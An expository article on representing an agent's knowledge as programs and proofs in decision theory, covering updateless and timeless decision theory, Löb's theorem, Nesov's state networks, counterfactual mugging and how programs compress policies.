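# Representing an agent's states of knowledge as programs and proofs in decision theory

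## Agents as programs, and what a state of knowledge is

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose among actions when the result also depends on facts it may not know. Any such theory needs a way to represent the agent's state of knowledge, which is everything the agent has observed or inferred by the time it chooses. The obvious way is to list the agent's beliefs. A short forum comment from 2009 proposed starting instead with a general program or proof and filling in particular observations and actions to get the state of knowledge. The comment came out of a discussion that treated agents as pieces of code, and most of the tools for developing its proposal come from mathematical logic.

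### Decision problems and policies

A decision problem lists what the agent might observe, what it can do, and what each outcome is worth to it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), Zoe wants to feed a hen that may be in the yard, but she is afraid of a dog that may be there too. The hen always clucks, the dog never barks, and Zoe can hear the yard but cannot see it. So her possible observations are clucking and silence, and her actions are going out and staying in. Suppose that feeding the hen is worth 1 to her, meeting the dog −3, and staying in 0.

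A policy is a function that assigns an action to each possible observation. With two observations and two actions, Zoe has four policies. If the hen is there half the time and the dog is independently there a quarter of the time, going out only when she hears a cluck earns her 1/8 on average. Always staying in earns 0, always going out loses 1/4, and going out only when she hears silence loses 3/8.

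Zoe could also have found the best policy one case at a time, by waiting to learn whether there was a cluck and then picking the better action. Both methods give the same answer here because what she earns after a cluck does not depend on what she would have done in silence. Some of the problems below lack this independence.

### Knowledge as a set of possible worlds

The usual formal model of knowledge goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Zoe's yard can be in four conditions, or possible worlds: hen and dog, hen alone, dog alone, or neither. When she hears clucking, she can rule out the two worlds without a hen, but she cannot tell the other two apart. In this model, an agent knows a statement exactly when it is true in every world the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. Zoe therefore knows there is a hen. She does not know whether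 there is a dog, and she knows that she does not know. The model represents her whole state of knowledge as a set of worlds, and a new observation shrinks the set.

The model handles observation well but inference badly. If *p* is true in every world of the set, and *q* follows logically from *p*, then *q* is also true in every world of the set, so the agent knows *q*. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, points out that anyone who knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers, would then know all its theorems. His example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which nobody had settled when he wrote. If the conjecture is false, some even number above 2 is not such a sum. A finite check shows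 this, so the refutation follows from the axioms, and everyone who knows the axioms already knows that the conjecture is false. If the conjecture is true, it is necessarily true, so it holds in every possible world and everyone knows it. Either way, the model implies that mathematicians already know the answer.

*Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* points out that every agent in the model knows every tautology, however long the tautology and however little memory or time the agent has. Hintikka conceded in 1962 that a person may fail to see that *p* entails *q*. He first responded by changing the vocabulary, calling the position of someone who knows the axioms but denies a distant theorem "indefensible" rather than inconsistent. Later he added "impossible possible worlds", which contain a contradiction the agent has not noticed.

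Parikh finds repairs of this kind unsatisfying. He also rejects an appeal to computational complexity, the theory of how much time and memory problems require, because it applies to infinite families of questions. A single true statement always has a very short proof in some sound system, such as one that includes it as an axiom. His objection seems right about complexity classes, but it has less force against a model that specifies one program and tracks what that program has worked out so far.

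### The agent as source code

Wei Dai (2009) models an agent as a program with source code S in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. The program receives an input X, a string of bits that holds all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. It also has access to S. Dai asks what S should be.

Access to one's own source code can sound paradoxical, since a text that contains a complete copy of itself plus anything else would be longer than itself. The way out is quining, a trick whose name honours the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The program stores a template with a gap in it, and then fills the gap with a quotation of the template. Two lines of Python are enough:

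```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

Running them prints exactly those two lines. Instead of printing its own text, a program that can rebuild it this way can pass it to another routine, such as one that searches for proofs about the program. Two programs can refer to each other in the same way. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use this in *Embedded Agency* to write an agent and its universe as a pair of short programs.

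Their survey also explains the motivation for this approach. Textbook decision theory puts the agent outside its environment, like a player with a game controller. The environment is a function from actions to results, and the agent looks for the action with the best result. An agent that is part of the world has no such function available. Its own choice is a fact about the world, and the world may contain copies of it.

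In Dai's version, the world is a program P that calls S as a subroutine. The question of what happens if S returns Y rather than Z on input X then has a definite meaning, because every program that calls S with X receives Y, and one can trace the difference through the rest of the run. The output of S also settles something about programs that never mention S but call another program S′, if S′ is suitably related to S. For example, S′ might always give the same output as S, always give the first bit of S's output, or agree with S on only some inputs. A logical dependence is a relation between two computations in which fixing the output of one settles, by proof, something about the output of the other.

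An agent unsure which world it is in gets a list of programs P₁, P₂, P₃, … and a utility function over their possible execution histories. For each candidate output Y, it estimates how probable each combination of histories would be if it returned Y, and it returns the Y with the highest expected utility. The estimates come from what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine". He does not specify how this subroutine works, because a real agent is not logically omniscient and cannot immediately tell what each program does. He also does not specify how to translate anyone's preferences about the physical universe into preferences about programs.

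### Two standard problems

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, runs as follows. A very reliable predictor sets out two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000. The opaque one holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes and left. An agent that takes both gets $1,000 more than it would by leaving the transparent box, whatever the opaque one contains; yet agents that take only the opaque box walk away with a million, and agents that take both walk away with a thousand. Written as a program, with a predictor that runs the agent's code, the situation looks like this:

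```
def world():
    opaque = 1000000 if S("boxes") == "one" else 0
    if S("boxes") == "one":
        return opaque
    return opaque + 1000
```

The world program calls S twice, once for the prediction and once for the choice. Both calls return the same value, so the world program can return only 1,000,000 or 1,000. It could return 1,001,000 only if the two calls returned different values.

The prisoner's dilemma has two players, who choose at the same time and, in the one-shot version, only once. Each can cooperate or defect. The numbers vary between authors; a common choice is this, with the row player's payoff first:

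| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does, so two players who reason this way get 1 each, although both would prefer 2 each. In the twin version, the players run the same source code and have had the same experiences, so their choices must match. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether such an agent should act as though it were controlling both players. Standard theories disagree on this.

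### Updateless decision theory

Dai's proposal later became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). In the form relevant here, an agent should choose the policy that is best from its standpoint before any observation, then do what that policy assigns to the observation it gets. An ordinary agent instead updates first, discarding the worlds that its observation rules out, and then looks for the best action in the worlds that remain.

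*Towards a New Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with counterfactual mugging. The agent starts with $100, and a predictor named Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for the $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the money on heads. An agent that has seen heads and updated on it considers only the choice between keeping $100 and having nothing, so it refuses. Before the toss, if the predictor is perfect, a policy of paying leaves the agent with $5,050 on average, compared with $100 for refusing. Paying also has the higher average with an imperfect predictor, provided it makes the favourable prediction more than one percentage point likelier.

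UDT gives the same results as ordinary updating when no predictor or copy links one branch to another. In Dai's example, an agent must predict each draw from an urn of five red and five white balls. The best policy assigns red a probability equal to the share of the remaining balls that are red, which is 4/9 after a first red ball. The agent arrives at this policy without ever setting the probability of a world to zero.

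Dai's 2009 algorithm does not quite fit the definition just given, because it picks the best output only for the input X that it has received. A comment under the post describes something closer to a policy, in which the agent imagines that its creator had time to write a giant table of the best output for every input, and returns the entry for X. The two procedures can differ when copies of one program receive different inputs and have to coordinate their outputs, since only the table fixes all the outputs together.

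### What it means to prove something about a program

All of this relies on the agent finding out what follows from its own output, and a proof is the most exact form that such a finding can take. The language of PA has symbols for numbers, addition and multiplication, but none for programs. Kurt Gödel's coding method represents programs in this language by assigning each symbol a number, so that any text, including a program or the full record of its run, becomes a single number. The claim that S outputs Y on input X then becomes the claim that some number codes a correct run of S from X to Y. If S does output Y, PA proves this, because each step of the run is a small calculation that the axioms settle. PA proves only some of the true claims about all inputs, or about a program that never stops.

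A program can check whether a proof is correct, so whether a sentence is provable is also a fact about programs. For any sentence A of arithmetic, another sentence states that some number codes a correct proof of A from the axioms of PA. We write that sentence as □A, following *A primer on provability logic*. A later section covers the modal logic calculus for □.

We trust PA, so we believe that whatever it proves is true. One would like PA to prove this about itself, that is, to prove □P → P for every sentence P. It cannot, unless it is inconsistent. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked what follows about a sentence that asserts its own provability, and Martin Löb's answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, was a more general result:

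**Löb's theorem.** If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

The proof uses three properties of provability, the derivability conditions:

- **D1.** If PA proves A, then PA proves □A. (Write out the proof of A and check it inside arithmetic.)
- **D2.** PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). (Joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A gives a proof of B.)
- **D3.** PA proves □A → □□A. (PA can carry out the reasoning behind D1 itself.)

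D1 applies only to theorems. *Löb's Lemma*, a post on a shorter route to the result, notes that if A follows from an extra assumption X, □A need not follow from X, because □ means provable in PA, not provable in PA with X added.

The proof also uses the diagonal lemma, the arithmetical counterpart of quining. By this lemma, for any property PA can express, there is a sentence that PA proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. Now suppose that PA proves □P → P.

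1. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence L such that PA proves L ↔ (□L → P).
2. So PA proves L → (□L → P).
3. By D1, PA proves □(L → (□L → P)).
4. By D2, PA proves □L → □(□L → P).
5. By D2 again, PA proves □L → (□□L → □P).
6. By D3, PA proves □L → □□L.
7. From 5 and 6, PA proves □L → □P.
8. From 7 and the supposition, PA proves □L → P.
9. By the equivalence in 1, PA proves L.
10. By D1, PA proves □L.
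11. From 8 and 10, PA proves P.

The proof uses the supposition only at step 8. *Proof of Löb's theorem*, on the online mathematics reference Arbital, illustrates the idea by taking P to be "I am Santa Claus". L then amounts to "if this sentence is provable, I am Santa Claus". Anyone allowed to assume that provable sentences are true can prove L, and from L can prove "I am Santa Claus". The theorem blocks this absurdity because PA can prove □P → P only if it also proves P. When P is 0 = 1, this becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Proving □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 would prove that PA is consistent, so PA can prove its own consistency only if it also proves 0 = 1.

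Löb's theorem implies that the following program outputs 1. The program uses quining to write down the sentence P, "this program outputs 1", searches through all the proofs of PA for a proof of P, and outputs 1 if it finds one. It follows from the code, and PA can prove, that if a proof of P exists, the program finds it and outputs 1. So PA proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem PA then proves P, so the search succeeds and the program outputs 1. This may be unintuitive, because nothing but the search itself would make P true, and so it seems that the search could just as well run forever.

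## A state of knowledge as a program with its inputs filled in

A program that takes no input, such as the one that searches for a proof of its own output, is a constant program, meaning that its code alone determines what it returns. An agent's program, however, takes input, and what the agent knows depends on the input it has received. In 2009 Vladimir Nesov suggested a representation of knowledge based on this fact, in two short comments under *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The first describes a structure he called a state network, and the second adds that its states are programs or proofs. The same exchange makes clear that Nesov wrote the comments, because Dai advised him by name to write longer posts and Nesov asked in reply whether his comment about state networks was understandable.

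### The state network

Nesov assumes that time passes in steps and that the agent is in one definite state at each step. The network grows outward from the agent's present state:

1. **Forward.** The agent is about to receive a binary observation, meaning one with two possible values. Add the state it would be in after each value.
2. **Backward.** The agent arrived at its present state by taking a binary action. Add the state it would have been in before each of the two actions.
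3. **Zigzag.** Step back to a time before the last observation, then forward along the other value. If the agent saw heads, this gives the state of an agent that saw tails, which is a counterfactual state in the usual sense.
4. Repeat these steps from every new state, any number of times.

Nesov gave no example, so this one is a reconstruction. An agent has one bit of memory. In each round it observes a new bit, briefly holds both, then outputs one and keeps the other. It has six possible states: 0 and 1 between rounds, and 00, 01, 10 and 11 mid-round, with the old bit written first. An "echo" agent outputs the new bit, and a "delay" agent outputs the old one.

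| State before acting | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Echo agent** | outputs 0, keeps 0 | outputs 1, keeps 0 | outputs 0, keeps 1 | outputs 1, keeps 1 |
| **Delay agent** | outputs 0, keeps 0 | outputs 0, keeps 1 | outputs 1, keeps 0 | outputs 1, keeps 1 |

From 0, the echo agent's forward steps lead to 00 and 01, and both of these lead back to 0. Backward steps from 0 lead to 00 if the agent has just output 0, and to 01 if it has just output 1. This network therefore contains only 0, 00 and 01, and the other three states form a second network. The delay agent can get from 0 to 01 and then to 1, so all six of its states belong to one network.

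Every path through a network also runs in reverse, so the networks divide the states into equivalence classes, with each state in exactly one network. Nesov concludes that an agent in one network "couldn't" be in another, in a generalised sense. An echo agent that starts with 0 will never hold a 1 between rounds, whatever it observes.

The two agents show that which states belong together depends on the agent's algorithm. Nesov went further and wrote that choosing an algorithm is equivalent to choosing the networks. This is true only if a network includes its steps and their labels as well as its states. For example, the delay agent and an agent that outputs the opposite of its old bit and keeps the new one both have a single network of six states, but their algorithms are different.

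Nesov wrote, "I'm not really sure what to do with this construction". He was unsure whether the other networks should matter to an agent's choice. If observations should not influence the choice of a strategy, neither should the fact that the agent is in one network rather than another, so the other networks ought to count equally. But their states are "not even counterfactual", since no zigzag reaches them.

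Dai's algorithm suggests an answer that neither of them gave. It lets the agent ignore a world program if that program never calls the agent with the input in question and is logically independent of the agent's output. By this test, what an echo agent would do in state 10 matters if some world the designer cares about contains such an agent or a predictor that predicts what one would do, whether or not state 10 is in the agent's present network.

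### Is an action an observation in reverse?

The backward step treats an action as a time-reversed observation. Nesov was considering a deterministic, reversible world, whose present state fixes both its past and its future. He wrote that actions and observations in such a world are dual under time reversal, meaning that each takes the other's role when time runs backwards.

One reader replied that actions and observations seemed to stay the same when time is reversed, because an observation changes the agent's state and an action changes the environment's state whichever way time runs. The same reader then suggested making sense of the duality by treating events as a game in which actions are the agent's moves and observations are the environment's. A point where the agent moves when the game is read from left to right becomes a point where the environment moves when it is read from right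 to left.

Another comment in the thread, apparently also Nesov's, has a more direct answer. According to the comment, observations add to the agent's state and actions take something away from it, rather than both accumulating as a history. The echo and delay agents fit this description, because they go from one bit to two when they observe and back to one when they act. With time reversed, an action adds a bit. The comment also describes the line between the agent's state and what goes in or out as rather arbitrary.

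This answer works for agents that forget whatever they output, but most agents remember at least some of what they have done. If an agent keeps a copy of every action, its present state shows which action it took last, and a backward step leads to just one earlier state. Branching then happens only at observations, and the network is the tree of everything the agent might have observed since it started. Zigzags still make sense for such an agent, but actions and observations are no longer symmetric.

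### States as programs or proofs

Dai understood the comment on his second reading but did not know what to make of it either, and asked why anyone would think about agents this way. Nesov answered that the network represented UDT more or less directly. Actions depend on states of knowledge, so one can ask about the geometry of the transitions between those states.

He also thought it could show where logical dependence comes from. One source is an algorithm that several computations share. Nesov added observations and actions as further sources. All the states that follow an observation depend on it, and all the states that precede an action depend on that action. When several actions depend on one observation, they also depend on each other. Suppose Zoe has a policy of fetching corn and unlocking the gate if she hears a cluck, and of doing neither otherwise. Fetching the corn does not cause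 her to unlock the gate, but anyone who knows the policy and learns that she fetched the corn can prove that she unlocked the gate.

Nesov makes the proposal in one sentence of the reply. He proposes that the states in the network are programs or proofs, and that the actions and observations are variables in more general programs, which "resolve into specific states of knowledge" when the variables receive values. He mentions a relation to game semantics and describes the idea as one dimension along which to compress the representation of knowledge. He gives no definition, example or theorem and does not say which kind of program or proof he means.

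The sentence does fit his claim elsewhere in the thread that everything an agent can ever come to know results from computations it runs with its own source code, taking into account its interaction with the environment. If he is right, a list of beliefs records what the program has produced so far, and one can represent the program instead.

### A reconstruction with three inputs

The simplest way to make the proposal precise is to write a parameterised program, meaning one with open inputs, K(o₁, a₁, o₂). Here o₁ is a first observation, a₁ an action and o₂ a second observation, each either 0 or 1. This program and the readings of it below are reconstructions.

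Zoe is again listening to the yard, and o₁ = 1 if she hears a cluck. She then whistles (a₁ = 1) or keeps quiet (a₁ = 0), and listens for paws (o₂ = 1 if she hears them). Only the dog makes that sound. It always comes running when someone whistles, and it sometimes runs about when no one does.

```
def K(o1, a1, o2):
    hen = "hen" if o1 == 1 else "no hen"
    if o2 == 1:
        dog = "dog"
    elif a1 == 1:
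        dog = "no dog"
    else:
        dog = "dog unknown"
    return o1, a1, o2, hen, dog
```

Three binary inputs give eight resolved states:

| o₁ (cluck) | a₁ (whistle) | o₂ (paws) | What Zoe has worked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no hen, dog unknown |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | no hen, dog |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | no hen, no dog |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no hen, dog |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | hen, dog unknown |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | hen, dog |
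| 1 | 1 | 0 | hen, no dog |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | hen, dog |

The fifth and seventh rows differ only in the whistle. Zoe hears no paws in either case, but the silence is informative only if she has whistled. In the second and fourth rows she reaches the same conclusions in different ways. The model with four possible worlds would assign both rows the same state. K distinguishes them, since a state of knowledge includes everything the agent can reason from.

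K treats Zoe as an agent who remembers her action, so the action is an input here. Zoe's own policy settles a₁, but K leaves it open because she has yet to choose that policy. Once she decides to whistle only after a cluck, a₁ always equals o₁, and only the first two rows and the last two can occur. Nesov opened his first comment by saying that which instances of the agent are possible depends on what the agent chooses.

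Now suppose Zoe has heard a cluck, so that o₁ is 1 and the other two inputs are still open. The program that remains is:

```
def K1(a1, o2):
    if o2 == 1:
        dog = "dog"
    elif a1 == 1:
        dog = "no dog"
    else:
        dog = "dog unknown"
    return 1, a1, o2, "hen", dog
```

The test for the hen has gone, because its result is now settled. Computer scientists call this partial evaluation: running the parts of a program that depend only on known inputs and leaving the rest as a new program. A theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene shows that one can always obtain such a program mechanically. Number all programs, and write φₑ for the function that program number *e* computes. Then there is a computable function *s* such that, for every program *e* with three inputs,

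φ_s(e, x)(y, z) = φₑ(x, y, z) for all x, y and z,

where φ_s(e, x) is the function computed by program number *s*(e, x). In general one can fix *m* inputs and leave *n* open, and so the result is known as the s-m-n theorem.

The theorem guarantees less than the example suggests, because the simplest *s* just adds a line to the program that sets o₁ to 1. This makes the program longer and does none of its computation in advance. A partial evaluator tries to simplify the result, but the theorem does not imply that it will succeed.

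The word "resolve" is ambiguous here. With all three inputs supplied, K becomes a constant program, and the state of knowledge could be either that program or its output. For K the difference is trivial, but if the program instead tested Goldbach's conjecture up to some enormous number, an agent could hold the program for years without knowing the result. Treating the output as the state would bring back a form of logical omniscience, since the agent would know at once whatever its program eventually computes. Using the unrun program instead avoids this, but then an agent that has finished the calculation is in the same state as one that has not started. To distinguish them, the representation would also have to record how much of the program has run.

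### Proofs with open assumptions

Nesov wrote "programs/proofs" as though the two were interchangeable, and there is a precise sense in which they are. The Curry–Howard correspondence, named after the logicians Haskell Curry and William Howard, matches proofs in certain logical systems with programs in certain programming languages:

| Logic | Programming | Zoe |
|---|---|---|
| a statement | a type of data | "there is a hen" |
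| a proof of the statement | a program that returns data of that type | her evidence for the hen |
| an open assumption | a variable without a value | a cluck she has yet to hear |
| a proof of "if A, then B" | a function from A to B | a rule that turns a cluck into evidence for a hen |
| simplifying a proof | running a program | working out the conclusion |

Zoe starts with two pieces of background knowledge. Let *r* be a proof that if there was a cluck, there is a hen. Let *t* be a proof that if she whistled, then if no paws followed, there is no dog. Write *x* for evidence of a cluck, *y* for evidence that she whistled and *z* for evidence that no paws followed. Then the pair (r(x), t(y)(z)) proves that there is a hen and no dog. This proof has three open assumptions. Turning them into inputs gives

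λx. λy. λz. (r(x), t(y)(z)),

where λx marks *x* as an input. When Zoe hears a cluck, she obtains actual evidence *c*, and filling it in leaves

λy. λz. (r(c), t(y)(z)).

She has now proved part of the conclusion and still needs two pieces of evidence for the rest.

This proof covers only the row 1, 1, 0 of the table. A proof that covers all eight rows must split into cases, as K does with its `if` statements. The simplest form of the correspondence uses constructive logic, in which a proof of "A or B" contains a proof of A or a proof of B, and a label that shows which. In this logic there is no general proof that "there was a cluck or there was no cluck". When Zoe listens, her observation supplies the proof that the case split needs.

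Curry–Howard identifies a proof with a program, which is different from proving something about a program, as PA can. For example, PA proves that K never returns "dog unknown" after a whistle. This is a fact about four possible runs of K, not the output of any of them. Nesov's phrase could mean that an agent's knowledge is an incomplete proof, which observations complete, or that the agent has a program and proves theorems about what that program or another will do. Agents that choose an action by proving its consequences use proofs in the second way.

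### Observations as moves in a game

The remark about game semantics suggests a third description of K. Game semantics interprets a statement or program through a game between two players. Here the environment supplies o₁, Zoe replies with a₁, and the environment supplies o₂. Each completed play is one of the eight resolved states. A policy for Zoe is a strategy, a rule that gives her reply to each opening move. She has four strategies, and each is compatible with four of the eight plays.

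A footnote elsewhere in the thread cites a 2007 paper by the computer scientist Samson Abramsky for the idea that a formula is true when the corresponding strategy in a certain game wins. Suppose Zoe wins if she ends up knowing whether there is a dog. The claim that she can always achieve this is

∀o₁ ∃a₁ ∀o₂ (Zoe knows whether there is a dog).

The environment picks a value for each ∀ ("for every") and Zoe picks one for each ∃ ("there is"). The formula is true because whistling wins against every pair of observations, as the table shows. If she keeps quiet, she loses whenever no paws follow.

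This reading is useful for decision theory because it separates the variable the agent controls (a₁) from those the agent has to find out (o₁ and o₂), whereas K lists them side by side. It can also represent games of imperfect information, in which a player must move without seeing everything that has happened. If Zoe had to decide about the whistle before listening, a₁ could not depend on o₁, so ∃a₁ would have to come first in the formula.

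### Counterfactual mugging with the coin left open

Nesov had devised counterfactual mugging to show where choosing without updating gives the better result, and Dai credited him with the solution as well as the problem. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai writes the problem as a program with the coin as its input. Lightly rewritten, the program is:

```
def world(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "heads" and S("heads") == "pay":
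        balance = balance - 100
    if coin == "tails" and predict(S, "heads") == "pay":
        balance = balance + 10000
    return balance
```

On tails, nobody asks the agent for anything, and the world never calls S("tails"). It calls the predictor, which forecasts S("heads"). The agent's answer to a single input therefore affects its balance on both sides of the coin. With a perfect predictor, the averages given earlier break down like this:

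| S("heads") | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Filling in the coin as heads and simplifying, as with K, leaves a program that returns 0 if the agent pays and 100 if it refuses. This program no longer includes the predictor, which provided the only reason to pay. An agent that updates uses only this smaller program, and correctly calculates from it that refusing is better. An updateless agent judges its policy by the original program, in which the coin is still an open input, so it has to keep that program after learning how the coin landed. In the state network, seeing heads and seeing tails are one zigzag apart.

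The same program can be used with an imperfect predictor. Let *p* be the probability that the predictor forecasts payment if the agent would pay, and *q* the probability that it forecasts payment if the agent would refuse. Paying gives an average of ½ × 0 + ½ × (100 + 10,000p), and refusing gives ½ × 100 + ½ × (100 + 10,000q). Paying is therefore better when p − q is greater than 1/100, a margin of one percentage point. With a predictor that is right nine times in ten, the averages are 4,550 for paying and 600 for refusing. If the predictor's forecast does not depend on S, then *p* equals *q* and a policy of paying loses 50 on average compared with refusing. Dai's agent has to examine the predictor's code to find out which case it is in.

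Gary Drescher pointed out in the thread that his book *Good and Real* contains a similar case. In his version of Newcomb's problem, which involves two simulations of the agent, the agent finds the large box empty. Drescher argues that it should still give up the $1,000. He thought Nesov's version clearer because it needs only one simulation and the agent simply learns how the coin fell.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was working on a related theory, asked whether Dai's solution would still work if the coin were replaced by a digit of π. Suppose Omega asks for the money if the trillionth digit is even, and otherwise pays out according to its prediction. A program that calculates the digit has no input to leave open, because its code determines the answer even though the agent has not worked it out. One can still write the parity as a variable, but one of its two values describes an arithmetically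 impossible situation, and the agent needs a way to assign that situation a probability until it has done the calculation. Another participant had thought of the same decision rule with a colleague months earlier but had not written it up, partly because the rule assumes a logically omniscient agent, which would never be uncertain about the digit. Nesov's variables stand for actions and observations, so they do not cover the result of a calculation.

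## What a shared program compresses, and what it cannot

When Nesov mentioned compression, he did not specify what would become shorter or by how much. The comments on Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post from the same month (August 2009), contain a fuller argument. Nesov almost certainly wrote it. A reply to the commenter refers to "your updateless decision theory", which Yudkowsky's post credits to Nesov and Dai, and the argument uses "logical dependence" and "state of knowledge" as Nesov does in his other comments.

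### A graph with a node for a calculation

Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory, in which an agent chooses as though it controlled the output of the computation it runs, including in every other copy or simulation of that computation. The theory uses causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows lead from causes to effects. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed much of their mathematics.

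Yudkowsky's example is a pair of calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both about to multiply 123 by 456. Someone may know the exact initial state of each calculator without having done the multiplication. An ordinary causal graph then treats the two displays as independent, since all their causes are already known. But anyone who sees 56,088 on Mars can conclude that Venus shows 56,088 too. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each calculator. If three slightly unreliable calculators showed 56,088, 56,088 and 56,086, each display would be evidence about that node.

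The agent's decision gets a node of the same kind. To evaluate an action, the agent sets this node to the action and follows the arrows to every place where the computation runs. Yudkowsky's longer paper, *Timeless Decision Theory*, presents these nodes as a compact way to represent uncertainty about correlated computations, because one node is enough for any number of calculators running the same computation.

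### Two copies of one mind

In a comment, Nesov considers how much an agent can do through a shared computation. Suppose someone sends a perfect simulation of the agent's mind off on a spaceship. As long as neither the agent nor the simulation receives observations from outside, they run identical computations and reach identical decisions. By deciding what to do at home, the agent also determines what happens on the ship, even though no signal could get there in time. Nesov called this logical control. Another participant preferred to say that an agent has a choice about such things, because "control" suggests causation.

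The two copies can also learn something new and stay synchronised. If the ship is a light year away, the agent can send it a report and wait a year before reading the same report, so that both read it at the same moment. Nesov pointed out that observations could stream in both directions like this, continually updating both copies. Whatever they learn becomes part of their shared knowledge, and they can use it in decisions that cover both.

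But if the agent at home reads this morning's news straight away, it knows something that the simulation does not, and its conclusions from the news no longer determine what the simulation does. Nesov thought that no agent can update on unshared knowledge and still handle logical dependence. He compared this to counterfactual mugging, where the agent's choice has to affect a world in which it never saw heads. He allowed updating if the agent can separate its knowledge into parts, according to what depends on what and what it can use to control what.

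A short program shows one way to make this separation. It is a reconstruction, since Nesov gave no code:

```
def act(shared, private):
    rule = choose_rule(shared)
    return rule(private)
```

Both copies compute the same rule from their shared knowledge, and each then applies it to what it alone has seen. For example, both might adopt the rule "repair the antenna if it is broken", and each would then inspect its own antenna. A copy's unshared knowledge can therefore affect what it does but must not affect which rule it adopts.

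### Refusing to update as a giant lookup table

Nesov asked Yudkowsky whether causal graphs could capture this idea. The reply, apparently Yudkowsky's, was that an updateless theory could probably use a causal graph that the agent never updates. But working out which computations resemble the agent's own would be a logical problem, which causal graphs do not solve.

Nesov thought an un-updated graph would miss the point. He compared refusing to update with using a giant lookup table (GLUT), which lists the correct response to every input. The table specifies what an agent should do but gives no method for working it out, and it is usually far too big to write down. An agent that never discards a possibility and picks its policy from a list of all policies has the same problem.

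Graphical models, which include causal graphs, are useful largely because they avoid this. They compress a probability distribution into a smaller form that people can calculate with directly. Nesov argued that copying such graphs into decision theory would not capture the structure of the decision problem. He thought a decision theory should instead update what it can, or hold "a lot of partially dependent states of knowledge in a single structure". The agent could then extract each decision without using knowledge that does not belong to that decision. He also suspected that this structure would make probability less important, because graphical models and logical dependence seemed to him to describe the same objects.

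He did not say how to build the structure. Yudkowsky admitted a related gap in his own theory, which did not fully explain how to draw a graph when computations depend on one another or when one computation reasons about another without simulating it exactly.

A parameterised program is a natural candidate for Nesov's single structure. For example, Zoe's program K represents eight partly dependent states of knowledge, and fixing o₁ leaves the four that agree with what she has heard. Connecting the two comments this way is a reconstruction, because the argument about lookup tables contains no mention of programs or proofs with open inputs.

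### How much a program can save

Suppose that an agent receives ten binary observations and then takes a binary action. Written as a table, its policy has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows. Each row can contain either action, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, a number with 309 digits. One of these policies is to act exactly when the number of 1s is odd, and its body is a single line of code:

```
def act(observations):
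    return sum(observations) % 2
```

With twenty observations, the table would have more than a million rows and the code would stay the same.

Graphical models can make a similar saving for probabilities. Suppose Zoe wants to know whether the hen is in the yard in each of ten successive minutes. There are 1,024 possible sequences, and their probabilities must add up to 1, so a complete table needs 1,023 numbers. If whether the hen is in the yard depends only on whether it was there a minute earlier, Zoe needs just 1 + 9 × 2 = 19 numbers: one probability for the first minute, and two for each of the other nine, since the hen may have been in the yard or out of it the minute before.

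The chain also makes calculation easier. If the hen is in the yard in the first minute and stays where it is with probability 0.9 each minute, Zoe can find the probability that it is in the yard in the tenth minute by updating a single number nine times, which gives about 0.57. With the table, she would have to add up the probabilities of the 256 sequences that begin and end in the yard, then divide by the probability that the hen starts there.

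All of this assumes the hen has no memory beyond the last minute. If its position could depend on everything it had done so far, Zoe would need 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 probabilities, and drawing the graph wouldn't reduce that number.

Dai's urn of five red and five white balls shows both kinds of saving in one policy. The agent may have to predict after any of 671 different histories. *Towards a New Decision Theory* includes a brute-force method, in which the agent generates random functions from histories to predictions and calculates the average score of each until it finds a good one. But the order of the draws does not matter, so the agent only needs to count the red balls *r* and white balls *w* it has seen. This reduces the 671 histories to 35 cases, and the formula (5 − r)/(10 − r − w) covers all of them.

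### Automata in repeated games

In a repeated game, the table grows with every round. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, the strategy tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. If the game lasts 100 rounds, a table of tit-for-tat with a row for each sequence of the opponent's moves has one row for the first round, two for the second, four for the third and so on, for a total of 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 rows, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as observations arrive, needs only two states to play the same strategy, one in which it cooperates and one in which it defects.

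Game theorists have used the number of states to measure how much memory a strategy requires, and found that taking this into account changes which strategies are worth playing. With the payoffs given earlier, someone who always cooperates with tit-for-tat gets 2 a round, or 200 over 100 rounds. Each defection gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in the next round, if there is one, so the only way to get more than 200 is to cooperate 99 times and then defect. Tit-for-tat makes the same move in all 100 rounds, so its opponent has to count rounds to know when to defect, which takes an automaton 100 states.

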